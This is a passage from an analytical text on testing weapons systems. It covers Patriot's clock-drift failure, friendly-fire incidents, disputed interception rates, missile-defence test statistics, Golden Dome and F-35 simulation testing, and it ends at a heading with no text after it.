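When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes signals only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and the battery can fire.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To turn the count into seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, as one third does in decimal:

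0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100...

The computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the program kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. This made the stored value too small by about 0.0000000954, or roughly one part in a million. The error grew with every tick of the clock. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it came to

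3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud moving at 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift after different running times:

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials in the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery guarding the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by five times that distance. The radar was searching the wrong part of the sky, so the computer could not track the Scud and the battery did not fire.

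Skeel noticed that the dropped digits could not explain this on their own. To predict the Scud's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times contain the same error, it almost disappears when the program subtracts one from the other. For two pulses one second apart, after 100 hours, the subtraction would be

360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000

But while adapting Patriot to fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and they did not insert it in all of them. The program could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

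360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433

The dropped digits did almost no harm while the whole program dropped them, but correcting only part of the program made them dangerous. Littlewood treated a repaired program as a new one because of this kind of risk.

### The warning from Israel

Testers could have run Patriot for two hours ten thousand times without seeing this failure, because the gate shifts by only about 14 metres in two hours and restarting the system resets the clock to zero. Daniels and Tudor's imaginary counter similarly fails only after 65,535 correct runs. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in fixed positions to protect cities and bases, so the operational profile now included running for days. A single test lasting more than 20 hours, with a simulated Scud at the end, could have exposed the fault. The Army carried out an endurance test after the war.

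The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, and on 11 February the project office received their finding that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. (American commanders had recorders too, but did not use them for fear of causing a shutdown.) Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, a single line of arithmetic gives the limit:

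8 hours × 50% ÷ 20% = 20 hours

GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Any crew could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange wartime transport.

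Learning from use had made the telephone network reliable, and it almost worked here. Users noticed the fault early and programmers fixed it within five days, but neither the new software nor a usable warning reached the crew in time.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

Patriot was used against ballistic missiles again during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth.

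Patriot batteries also fired at two friendly aircraft, which a U.S. Army statement identified as a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, and three crew members died. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

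Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Defense Science Board reported that the version then in use, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the board, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to get the problem properly fixed.

The exercises could not have shown how often such shootings would happen. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in an area with about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been

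41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million

chances to make a mistake, and two shootings would be less than one in a million. An exercise in which 500 flights each passed ten batteries would have about a 0.4% chance of producing one. But faulty identification signals were common enough for exercises to reveal them, so the Army and Air Force could have reduced the risk without knowing its size.

Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This approach is reasonable in a heavy missile attack, when there are many targets and little time. In Iraq, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles,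 fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. So how far a crew should trust an alarm depends on the operational profile as well as the software.

The crews were poorly prepared to catch these mistakes. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". That focus dated from the Gulf War, when Patriot crews had faced ballistic missiles.

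Many batteries were also isolated. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the communication links to routinely share what they detected, although people tend to assume they do. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak. The Eastport panel had wanted the parts of a missile shield to work alone so that one group's faults would not spread to the others. Patriot's experience shows a drawback of this design, since an isolated battery has nobody to correct its mistakes. The board recommended better links, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control by the operators.

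### The cruiser that shot down its own side's fighter

More human control does not help much if the people and the computer depend on the same faulty information. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser's first missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another.

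The Gettysburg uses Aegis, the air defence system that officials cited in the 1980s to show that complete testing was unnecessary. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the ship was also the first cruiser of its class to go through a major modernisation.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several equipment problems. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had been unreliable for weeks. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

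According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed and labelled the two jets "unknown". A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over the radio, but the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

None of these equipment faults made the shooting inevitable. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had enough information and time to prevent it. The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The cruiser had operated with the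 strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and it had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed poor cohesion, the lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge a mistaken decision among the causes.

Like a backup program, a human check helps most when it does not fail in the same situations as the computer, so the person needs a separate source of information. The Gettysburg's crew had other sources, including the carrier's staff and the radio, but did not use them well enough.

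### Faults in a part and failures between parts

The Dhahran failure began in one component. Running a single battery for a day would have revealed the timing fault, even without other units or an enemy. The result was worse because the project office and the crews had different ideas of what counted as a long run.

The loss of two aircraft in 2003 cannot be traced to one component in the same way. The software misclassified the aircraft and the identification system was unreliable, but these faults became dangerous in combination with isolated batteries, crowded skies and crews trained to trust an automatic system. The Defense Science Board described complex chains of events and often lacked the data to determine the exact causes.

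The Gettysburg also had faulty components, and some of the faults were not unique to that ship. Navy officials told The War Zone that the software problem affecting identification existed "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. But repairing the software would not have prepared the crews of the cruiser and the carrier to work together.

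Testing each part separately can find a time-conversion error or a transponder that does not answer. Testers have to put a real crew in front of a faulty display to find out how the crew responds, with friendly aircraft returning and other ships talking on the radio. The exercises also have to last long enough for equipment to break. One strike group official told the Navy's investigators that the joint training had lasted only two days and that the ships had hurried through a list of tasks, with no chance to try another method when one did not work.

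### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

It is much harder to tell whether an interceptor that exploded near a Scud destroyed the warhead than to notice a destroyed barracks or a lost fighter. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* reports that President George H. W. Bush visited Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, on 15 February 1991 and announced that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds.

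The Army's own estimate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed these figures for a panel of the American Physical Society. Patriot had engaged about 28 Scuds over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* reported that the Army had reduced its claims from more than 80% to 70% in Saudi Arabia, and from 50% to 40% in Israel. Combining the two countries gives the overall figures:

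(0.8 × 28 + 0.5 × 16) ÷ 44 ≈ 69%

(0.7 × 28 + 0.4 × 16) ÷ 44 ≈ 59%

These percentages suggest more precision than the evidence supports. No recorders were running on the American batteries, so the Army relied on crew reports, occasional printouts and crater inspections. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer examined about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, and by then people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success, although nobody had searched everywhere.

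Patriot's own displays were no better as evidence. According to Patriot's chief engineer, an interceptor could explode at up to six times the distance needed to destroy its target, and the system would still record a kill. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements, or four Scuds, and weaker evidence in another 16%. GAO was measuring the quality of the evidence, so the 9% is not Patriot's success rate.

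Iraq had also made its missiles harder to hit, apparently by accident. To double the Scud's range, Iraqi engineers had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. The modified missiles usually broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so the warhead fell on an irregular path with debris behind it. Parnas had warned in 1985 that an enemy might use decoys that no programmer had foreseen, and the debris partly acted as such a decoy. The Israelis studied the engagements during the war, partly to stop wasting interceptors on debris.

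### What the television pictures showed

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis looked for better evidence in news footage. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), they used the fireball of each exploding interceptor as a fixed point and measured the distance from it to the Scud's warhead.

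The cameras took 30 frames a second. At a height of 10 to 12 kilometres a Scud travels about 2,000 metres per second, so it moves about 70 metres between frames. The interceptor could have exploded at any moment between two frames, so the measured distance could be off by up to about 70 metres. Postol and Lewis therefore counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the warhead appeared at least three times that distance, or about 210 metres, from the centre of the fireball. After subtracting 70 metres for the uncertainty, the real distance was still at least about 140 metres. Patriot had to explode within five to ten metres of a warhead to destroy it.

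Postol and Lewis counted an attempt as a possible kill if the fireball, when it first appeared, covered the warhead. On film the fireballs were 50 to 400 metres across, so one could cover the warhead even when the Patriot had missed. This made the method much better at ruling out kills than at confirming them. They found many clear misses, a few hits that left the warhead intact, and no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

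Raytheon's engineers replied, in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, that these criteria "virtually guarantee 100% 'failure'". The complaint is partly fair, because a method that cannot confirm a kill will never produce a high success rate, however well the interceptors work. But it does not explain the clear misses. The disagreement was also partly about what counted as a success, since the Army credited Patriot with some Scuds that it thought the interceptors had knocked off course or caused to explode weakly.

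Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections to the video analysis and found them "largely wanting". They also found that its results flatly contradicted the Army's, and simple arithmetic shows why. The videos allowed Postol and Lewis to judge at least 27 of the 44 engagements. If none of those 27 destroyed a warhead, then even if Patriot destroyed the warhead in all the other 17, its success rate would be

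17 ÷ 44 ≈ 39%

which is well below 59%. The panel could not settle the matter by comparing the two sets of scores one Scud at a time, because the Army kept its own classified.

Israeli officials' estimates were closer to Postol's. Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, and Dan Shomron, who commanded the armed forces during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence as a whole makes the Army's 59% hard to believe, but it does not establish the true rate. The 3/n rule and every other statistical method depend on knowing which trials failed, and that information is missing for the 44 wartime engagements.

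The *Response* also argued that the dispute no longer mattered because Patriot had since had two major upgrades. A success rate from 1991 would be of little use in judging a later version, but the upgraded system would need its own evidence, which the Army could obtain only by recording what happened.

Observers had better information in 2003, when enough other sensors watched eight of the nine engagements for the Defense Science Board to count them as successes. Those missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. Even if Patriot stopped all nine, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives

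1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

so with 95% confidence its failure rate against missiles of that kind was below 28%. The nine engagements cannot support a stronger claim, and they provide little evidence about missiles that are faster or that release decoys.

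## American missile defence since 2002: testing in parts

Intercontinental missiles are much faster than the Iraqi missiles that Patriot faced in 2003, and their warheads can travel with decoys. The United States relies on Ground-based Midcourse Defense to stop them. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, counts 44 interceptors at two sites in Alaska and California. Each is a large rocket that carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle picks out the warhead with an infrared sensor, steers into its path and destroys it by collision, without explosives.

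The interceptors depend on infrared satellites to detect the launch, distant radars on land and at sea to track the warhead, and a command network called C2BMC to pass the data along. The network also connects the regional defences, which include Aegis ships, Patriot batteries and THAAD, a mobile system that stops shorter-range missiles late in their flight. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency has to make all these parts work together, although the Army, Navy and Space Force run some of them.

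In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty that had limited missile defences for 30 years. The Secretary of Defense freed the Missile Defense Agency from many of the usual steps in buying weapons, so that it could deploy new equipment "as soon as technologically possible". That December President George W. Bush ordered the first homeland interceptors into service by 2004, while engineers were still developing them. Prototypes had hit the target in five of eight tests. In the latest test, six days before Bush announced the decision, the kill vehicle had failed to separate from its rocket. By the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the first interceptors were already in silos in Alaska, but the test interceptor failed to launch both times.

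The case for deploying the system before proving it was that a limited defence soon might be better than a proven one later, and that engineers could improve the equipment in place. The telephone companies had improved their network that way, but they could learn from millions of calls a day. Nobody has fired a homeland interceptor at an enemy missile, so all the evidence about how well the interceptors hit their targets comes from tests.

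### Twelve hits in 20 tests

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, publishes a list of these tests, the *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record*. It has 21 entries from October 1999 to December 2023, with 12 hits, eight misses and one test in which the target malfunctioned and the crew did not launch. The group counts all 21 tests and gets a success rate of 57%, but 60% (12 of 20) is fairer because a test without a launch provides no evidence about the interceptor.

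The 3/n rule works only for a record without failures. For a mixed record, statisticians look for the lowest and highest success rates that could plausibly have produced it. If p is the chance of a hit and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of 20, the lower limit is the p at which 12 or more hits would be a 2.5% fluke:

Σ (k = 12 to 20) C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20−k) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.36

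The upper limit is the p at which 12 or fewer hits would be equally unlikely:

Σ (k = 0 to 12) C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20−k) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.81

So the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 36% to 81%. Suppose that North Korea launches ten missiles with one warhead each, and that commanders fire four interceptors at each warhead, using 40 of the 44. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all ten is

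(1 − (1 − p)^4)^10

| Success rate of one interceptor | Chance of stopping one warhead | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 97% | 77% |
| 81% | 99.9% | 99% |

The test record is consistent both with a defence that would usually let a nuclear warhead through and with one that almost never would. These figures assume that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, but four kill vehicles of the same design, tracking the same cluster of objects, might all home in on the same decoy.

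People also disagree about how to score the 2006 test. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* treats it as a failure because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. Michael Gilmore, as director of the Pentagon's operational test office, scored it "a hit, but not a kill". If it counts as a failure, there are 11 successes instead of 12, and the interval for the success rate becomes 32% to 77%.

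The system's reliability may well have improved, but there have been too few tests to measure the improvement. The first ten tests used prototypes, so a supporter could fairly object to counting them. Five of those failed, while seven of the ten since then have hit, including all four since 2014. But a shorter record gives a wider interval. Seven hits in ten are compatible with a hit rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and four in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 53%. Those four tests also took place over nine years, during which the agency changed the kill vehicle and the rocket.

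### What the tests left out

The success rate applies only to the test conditions, which were much easier than those of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) explains that the prototype interceptors all took off from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The early-warning radar in California that would guide a real interception was over the horizon, so testers used substitutes. In the first successful test, in 1999, the test range guided the interceptor instead of the defence's own sensors, according to CSIS. An operational radar first supplied the targeting data in 2006.

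Each test involved one target missile, so none tested the defence against several missiles at once. The crews also knew roughly what to expect. Only the last two tests up to 2019 were operational tests. In a real attack, nobody would tell the crew the missile's launch time or direction. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance singles out a 2013 Aegis test as one that planners meant to be realistic, because the crew was not given this information.

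Some test targets released decoys, and in March 2002 a prototype interceptor flew past two of them and hit the mock warhead. Decoys would be a bigger problem in a real attack, because an enemy could study the interceptor before choosing the number, shape and temperature of its decoy balloons.

In the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a group of physicists and engineers concluded that no missile defence had been shown to be effective against realistic intercontinental threats. They considered only an attack by North Korea, without multiple or manoeuvring warheads, and still expected American capabilities to remain low for 15 years. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the same conclusion when the society first published it (Breaking Defense, 2022). After a successful test in 2017, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the agency's director, said the test had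 replicated a real threat that worried the agency (Defense Daily, *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*). Syring and the physicists could both be right, because a test can copy one likely attack faithfully and still give little information about the other attacks an enemy might choose.

In 2021 the Missile Defense Agency reported a higher success rate of 92 hits in 112 attempts, or 82%, across all its programmes and Patriot. Most of those were against shorter-range missiles, so the total is a poor guide to how well the homeland interceptors work.

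### The test office's findings for 2025

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reviews major weapons tests and reports to Congress. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The office judged that the homeland system had demonstrated it could defend the country against a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures, provided all the sensors were working. It also judged that the regional defences had shown they could stop a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles, and realistic raids of short-range ones.

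This finding is favourable but narrow. In April 2026, a Pentagon official told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the country's ability to defend itself was limited and becoming less effective as threats advanced.

The office named the same five main challenges as the year before, and several of them make one another worse. Flight tests are too expensive to cover many kinds of attack, so the agency needs simulations to cover the rest. Accrediting those simulations requires measurements from realistic flight tests, but the agency often designs its flight tests to demonstrate a particular new feature instead, which the office has criticised since 2022. The tests have included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and the number of attacking missiles, the conditions for which the simulations most need data.

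Independent accreditation has sped up, but large gaps remain. Nobody has validated the models of the debris left by an interception, although the next interceptor's sensor may have to look through it. The agency had no accredited model of Patriot. Foreign missiles have been changing faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them. The office suggested adjustable targets, so that testers could vary a threat step by step instead of copying one missile at a time.

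The agency had been developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole system, from detection to interception. It withdrew funding for the simulation in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. The office concluded that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". The 12 hits in 20 tests therefore describe one weapon, and no comparable figure exists for the whole defence.

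Testers also carried out cyber-attacks on several parts of the system during the year, including the command network and a large new radar in Alaska, but nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against hackers under realistic conditions. Delays to other tests and unavailable equipment limited the testing, and the agency decided that some parts were untestable in their current form. An attack on one radar could mislead an interceptor thousands of kilometres away, and testing the radar alone would not show whether the crew at the other end would notice.

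In December 2024 the office rejected the agency's test plan because there were too few resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received full funding to replace a major test ship and part of the money for a second ship and its radar. The office said this resolved one of the main reasons for its decision. But the ships will not be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031, after the first version of Golden Dome is due.

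The Missile Defense Agency is also changing how often it tests. Its director, Collins (2026), promised a House subcommittee test opportunities at least every quarter, combining flight, ground and cyber tests. This should reveal faults in how the parts work together sooner, but it will not quickly establish how reliable the homeland interceptors are. Even if the agency attempted an interception every quarter, it would need about 60 hits in a row, over 15 years, to show a 95% success rate. The agency plans the first two full flight tests of the next interceptor for 2029 and delivery for 2030, so the new interceptor will enter service with a very short test record of its own.

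### Missiles over Israel, Qatar and Ukraine

The regional defences have faced raids larger than any test range could stage. Collins told the House subcommittee that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, 150 drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel on 13 April 2024, and more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October. Further attacks followed during the 12-day war of June 2025 and in March 2026, during the American operation Epic Fury. American forces fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, and the Navy used its newest Aegis interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, in combat for the first time.

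DOT&E accepted some of this as evidence. It found that THAAD had demonstrated capability against Iranian and Houthi missiles, and that its radars had kept track of targets during raids. When Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, Patriot "showed some capability in defending against a raid scenario".

The fighting also tested the connections between weapons. According to Collins, the command network let Aegis ships, THAAD batteries and Israeli systems fire at missiles that their own radars could not yet detect. Many Patriot batteries lacked such links in 2003.

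Collins said in April 2026 that the network "continues performing exactly as intended". He did not give the number of misses, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The full figures would be very informative, because an estimate from 20 trials can easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, while one from 200 trials with known outcomes would usually be within about seven. THAAD's public test record is 16 hits and no misses, which shows only that its failure rate is below about 17%.

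Ukraine has used Patriot against Russian missiles, but the Pentagon's test office reported that it had no access to the US Army's data on how well Patriot performed. In 1991 the problem was that American batteries recorded almost nothing. Without the Army's data or an accredited model of Patriot, the office finds one of the most heavily used parts of the system among the hardest to assess.

Engineers have learned a great deal from the fighting, whatever the success rate was. The agency analysed the engagements in detail, and DOT&E found this work highly valuable for improving software and tactics and choosing what to test next. Over the year before Collins's testimony, the agency sent 15 rapid software updates to ships already at sea, drawing on combat in the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. THAAD crews also received several new software versions, which DOT&E wanted to go through proper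 operational tests. That advice follows from the rule that a repaired program should be treated as a new one, but a commander who expects another raid next week has a good reason to use an update before those tests are finished.

Supporters of Golden Dome can point out that it would use many of the same radars, ships and links as the defence of Israel. The command network has shown that it can pass usable data between weapons in a war, so the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* goes too far when it argues that the successes in Israel are no evidence that Golden Dome will work. But it is right about the hardest part of the job, because the homeland interceptors took no part in the fighting, and intercontinental warheads are faster and can fly among decoys in space. Defending American cities against nuclear weapons also requires a higher success rate. If a defence stops 90% of 200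 conventional missiles, the 20 that get through do damage that a country can survive, whereas 20 nuclear warheads would destroy 20 cities.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. He later said it would cost $175 billion, be ready within three years and have a success rate of nearly 100%. Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) describes a mesh of existing and future sensors, communication links, jammers and interceptors, due in some form in summer 2028.

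No feasible number of tests could confirm a success rate close to 100%. In a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former astronaut, spoke of an ideal reliability of 99.99%. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take 30,000 interceptions without a miss.

The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, has since described a smaller goal. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he said in September the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would mainly connect existing weapons, and a second would add new technology by 2035. SDI's managers had narrowed their aims similarly by 1988. The narrower goal also makes the system easier to test, because a smaller attack is easier to simulate and to stage on a range.

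The programme held two large tests in the summer of 2026, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Brian Gibson, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to stress the test ranges more than ever before (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Guetlein told reporters that the tests had shown that the sensors, command system and weapons "are going to be effective against the threats as they are currently designed", according to Aerospace America (2026).

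Gibson's claim is easier to believe. Two tests can show that messages reach the right launcher in time, an achievement for equipment that different services built separately, but not that the defence would be effective against a range of threats. Officials also did not publish what equipment they used, what targets they faced or how many they hit. Guetlein himself called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what his office had to do for 2028.

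Officials plan an integrated test for 2028, with larger and more complex tests before it. In *For Golden Dome to work*, Mineiro, a former Republican staff director of a House subcommittee, gives a good example of why the whole chain needs testing. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of ground software used imperial units and another used metric. Each piece could have passed its own tests. Mineiro notes that Congress has asked for tests that run from detection to destruction and involve several components. These tests depend on funding. Guetlein warned in August that without funding from Congress "there is no Golden Dome" (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). By September, the Senate's majority leader thought that a large part of the 2027 money was unlikely to come through.

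The most disputed component is a layer of interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their boosters burn. Twelve companies are competing to build it and have to pass four "gates". They begin with a design and tests of components, then build hardware that can go into space, then prove that it works there, and finally prove that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon will not decide whether to buy until after the last gate. All 12 passed the first in August 2026, though they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Guetlein told Breaking Defense (2026) and other news outlets that he had not yet seen the results.

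This sequence is sensible and far more cautious than the decision of 2002. But passing all four gates would prove only that a few interceptors work, and the layer would need many more. The American Physical Society's study group calculated that stopping a single North Korean liquid-fuel missile would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit, because most of them would be out of range at any moment. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missile burns for a shorter time, which raises the number to 1,600, and a salvo of ten would take about 16,000. The interceptors would also have to fire almost automatically, less than a minute after the system confirmed a launch. Testers would therefore need to know how often the system would mistake something harmless for an attack, which they could not learn from a few successful interceptions.

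### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed most of the test office's staff. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing were at least part of the reason.

Defense Daily's *Kelly Pushes Hegseth On Golden Dome Reality, Cutting Pentagon Testers* describes how Kelly put this to Hegseth at the Senate hearing. Hegseth replied that the decision was not specific to Golden Dome. He blamed the office for "years and years of delays" and said it duplicated the work of others in the Pentagon. Kelly answered that Hegseth had cut the people who would make sure the shield worked before soldiers had to rely on it.

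The charge of duplication is partly fair, since the services and the Missile Defense Agency run the tests themselves. The office's staff watched only five of the 22 missile defence test events in fiscal 2025, according to its own table, and most of those they missed took place before the cuts. But an office that reviews plans and results can be useful without attending every test. This office refused to approve a test plan that lacked resources, and money for ships followed within a year. The agency that builds a system also has less reason than the office does to publish the finding that nobody can fully assess it.

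The first evidence of the cuts' effects appeared in 2026, when GAO, the congressional auditor, reported that staff reductions meant weapons were reaching the forces with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and survived attack (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In August the Pentagon stopped publishing the office's test reports. It argues that the cuts to the office save money, while critics say they could lead to costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Only the savings are certain, but Golden Dome is expensive enough for one mistake to outweigh them. Guetlein put its cost at $185 billion over ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a shield meeting the whole of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

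### Golden Dome and the advice of 1985

Today's regional defences come close to the separately testable groups that the Eastport panel wanted. A Patriot battery or an Aegis ship has its own radar, computers and interceptors, and can keep fighting if the network fails. The homeland interceptors are further from the panel's model because they depend on distant radars and satellites. The test office's favourable finding applies only when all of those are available.

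Golden Dome follows the panel's advice not to leave battle management until last. Its managers began their large tests with the command system, which Guetlein has called the project's "secret sauce". The gates for the orbital interceptors are also in a sensible order, from parts to the whole.

But the more the command system contributes, the less independent the parts become. Guetlein's office has set up a system called ApexR to combine sensor data and interpret them with artificial intelligence. If every layer of the defence works from the same picture, an error in that picture can defeat them all. Suppose that three layers each stop 60% of the warheads that reach them. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is

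0.4³ = 6.4%

Now suppose that in one attack out of ten, a new decoy or a hacker corrupts the shared picture and all three layers miss everything. The average share that gets through becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064 ≈ 15.8%

Separate tests of the three layers would still predict 6.4%. Testers could find the difference only by running all the layers together against decoys and cyber-attacks, in many simulated battles and some real flights. The Missile Defense Agency stopped funding the simulation that could have done this for the present system, and Golden Dome will need one even more. As an alternative, the panel proposed that each layer keep enough of its own sensors and software to work when the shared picture is wrong. Golden Dome's design is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its layers will be able to work this way.

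## The F-35: replacing the test range with a simulator

The Missile Defense Agency stopped paying for its simulation of a whole battle, but the F-35 test team finished one and flew 64 missions in it. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter, in separate versions for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. It has to attack targets inside heavily defended areas, so it relies on being hard to detect, jamming enemy radars and combining data from many sensors. To find out whether these capabilities worked together, testers had to send the aircraft against the defences it would meet in a war, but no American test range had enough of them.

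### What the ranges lacked

From 2018 to 2020, crews flew 89 trial missions over American ranges, where ground equipment imitated enemy radar signals. DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon test office's main report on the F-35, lists the density of these signals as one limit of the trials. Supporting aircraft also could not jam the imitation radars, though they would try to jam real ones.

The tests were also short of enemy aircraft. The hardest level of the trials of defence against enemy fighters required six opponents, four of them with the features of the latest stealth aircraft. Only one of the ten valid trials included an opponent of this kind, and older F-16s and F/A-18s played the enemy in most of the others. When there were too few of these, aircraft that the F-35s had "shot down" rejoined the fight as new opponents.

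Even these flights were partly simulated, because testers don't fire live missiles at piloted aircraft. Computers on the range calculated each simulated missile's path and whether it would hit, and controllers then removed the aircraft that were hit from the battle. Crews released real weapons in 75 separate events, against drones and ground targets.

### Inside the Joint Simulation Environment

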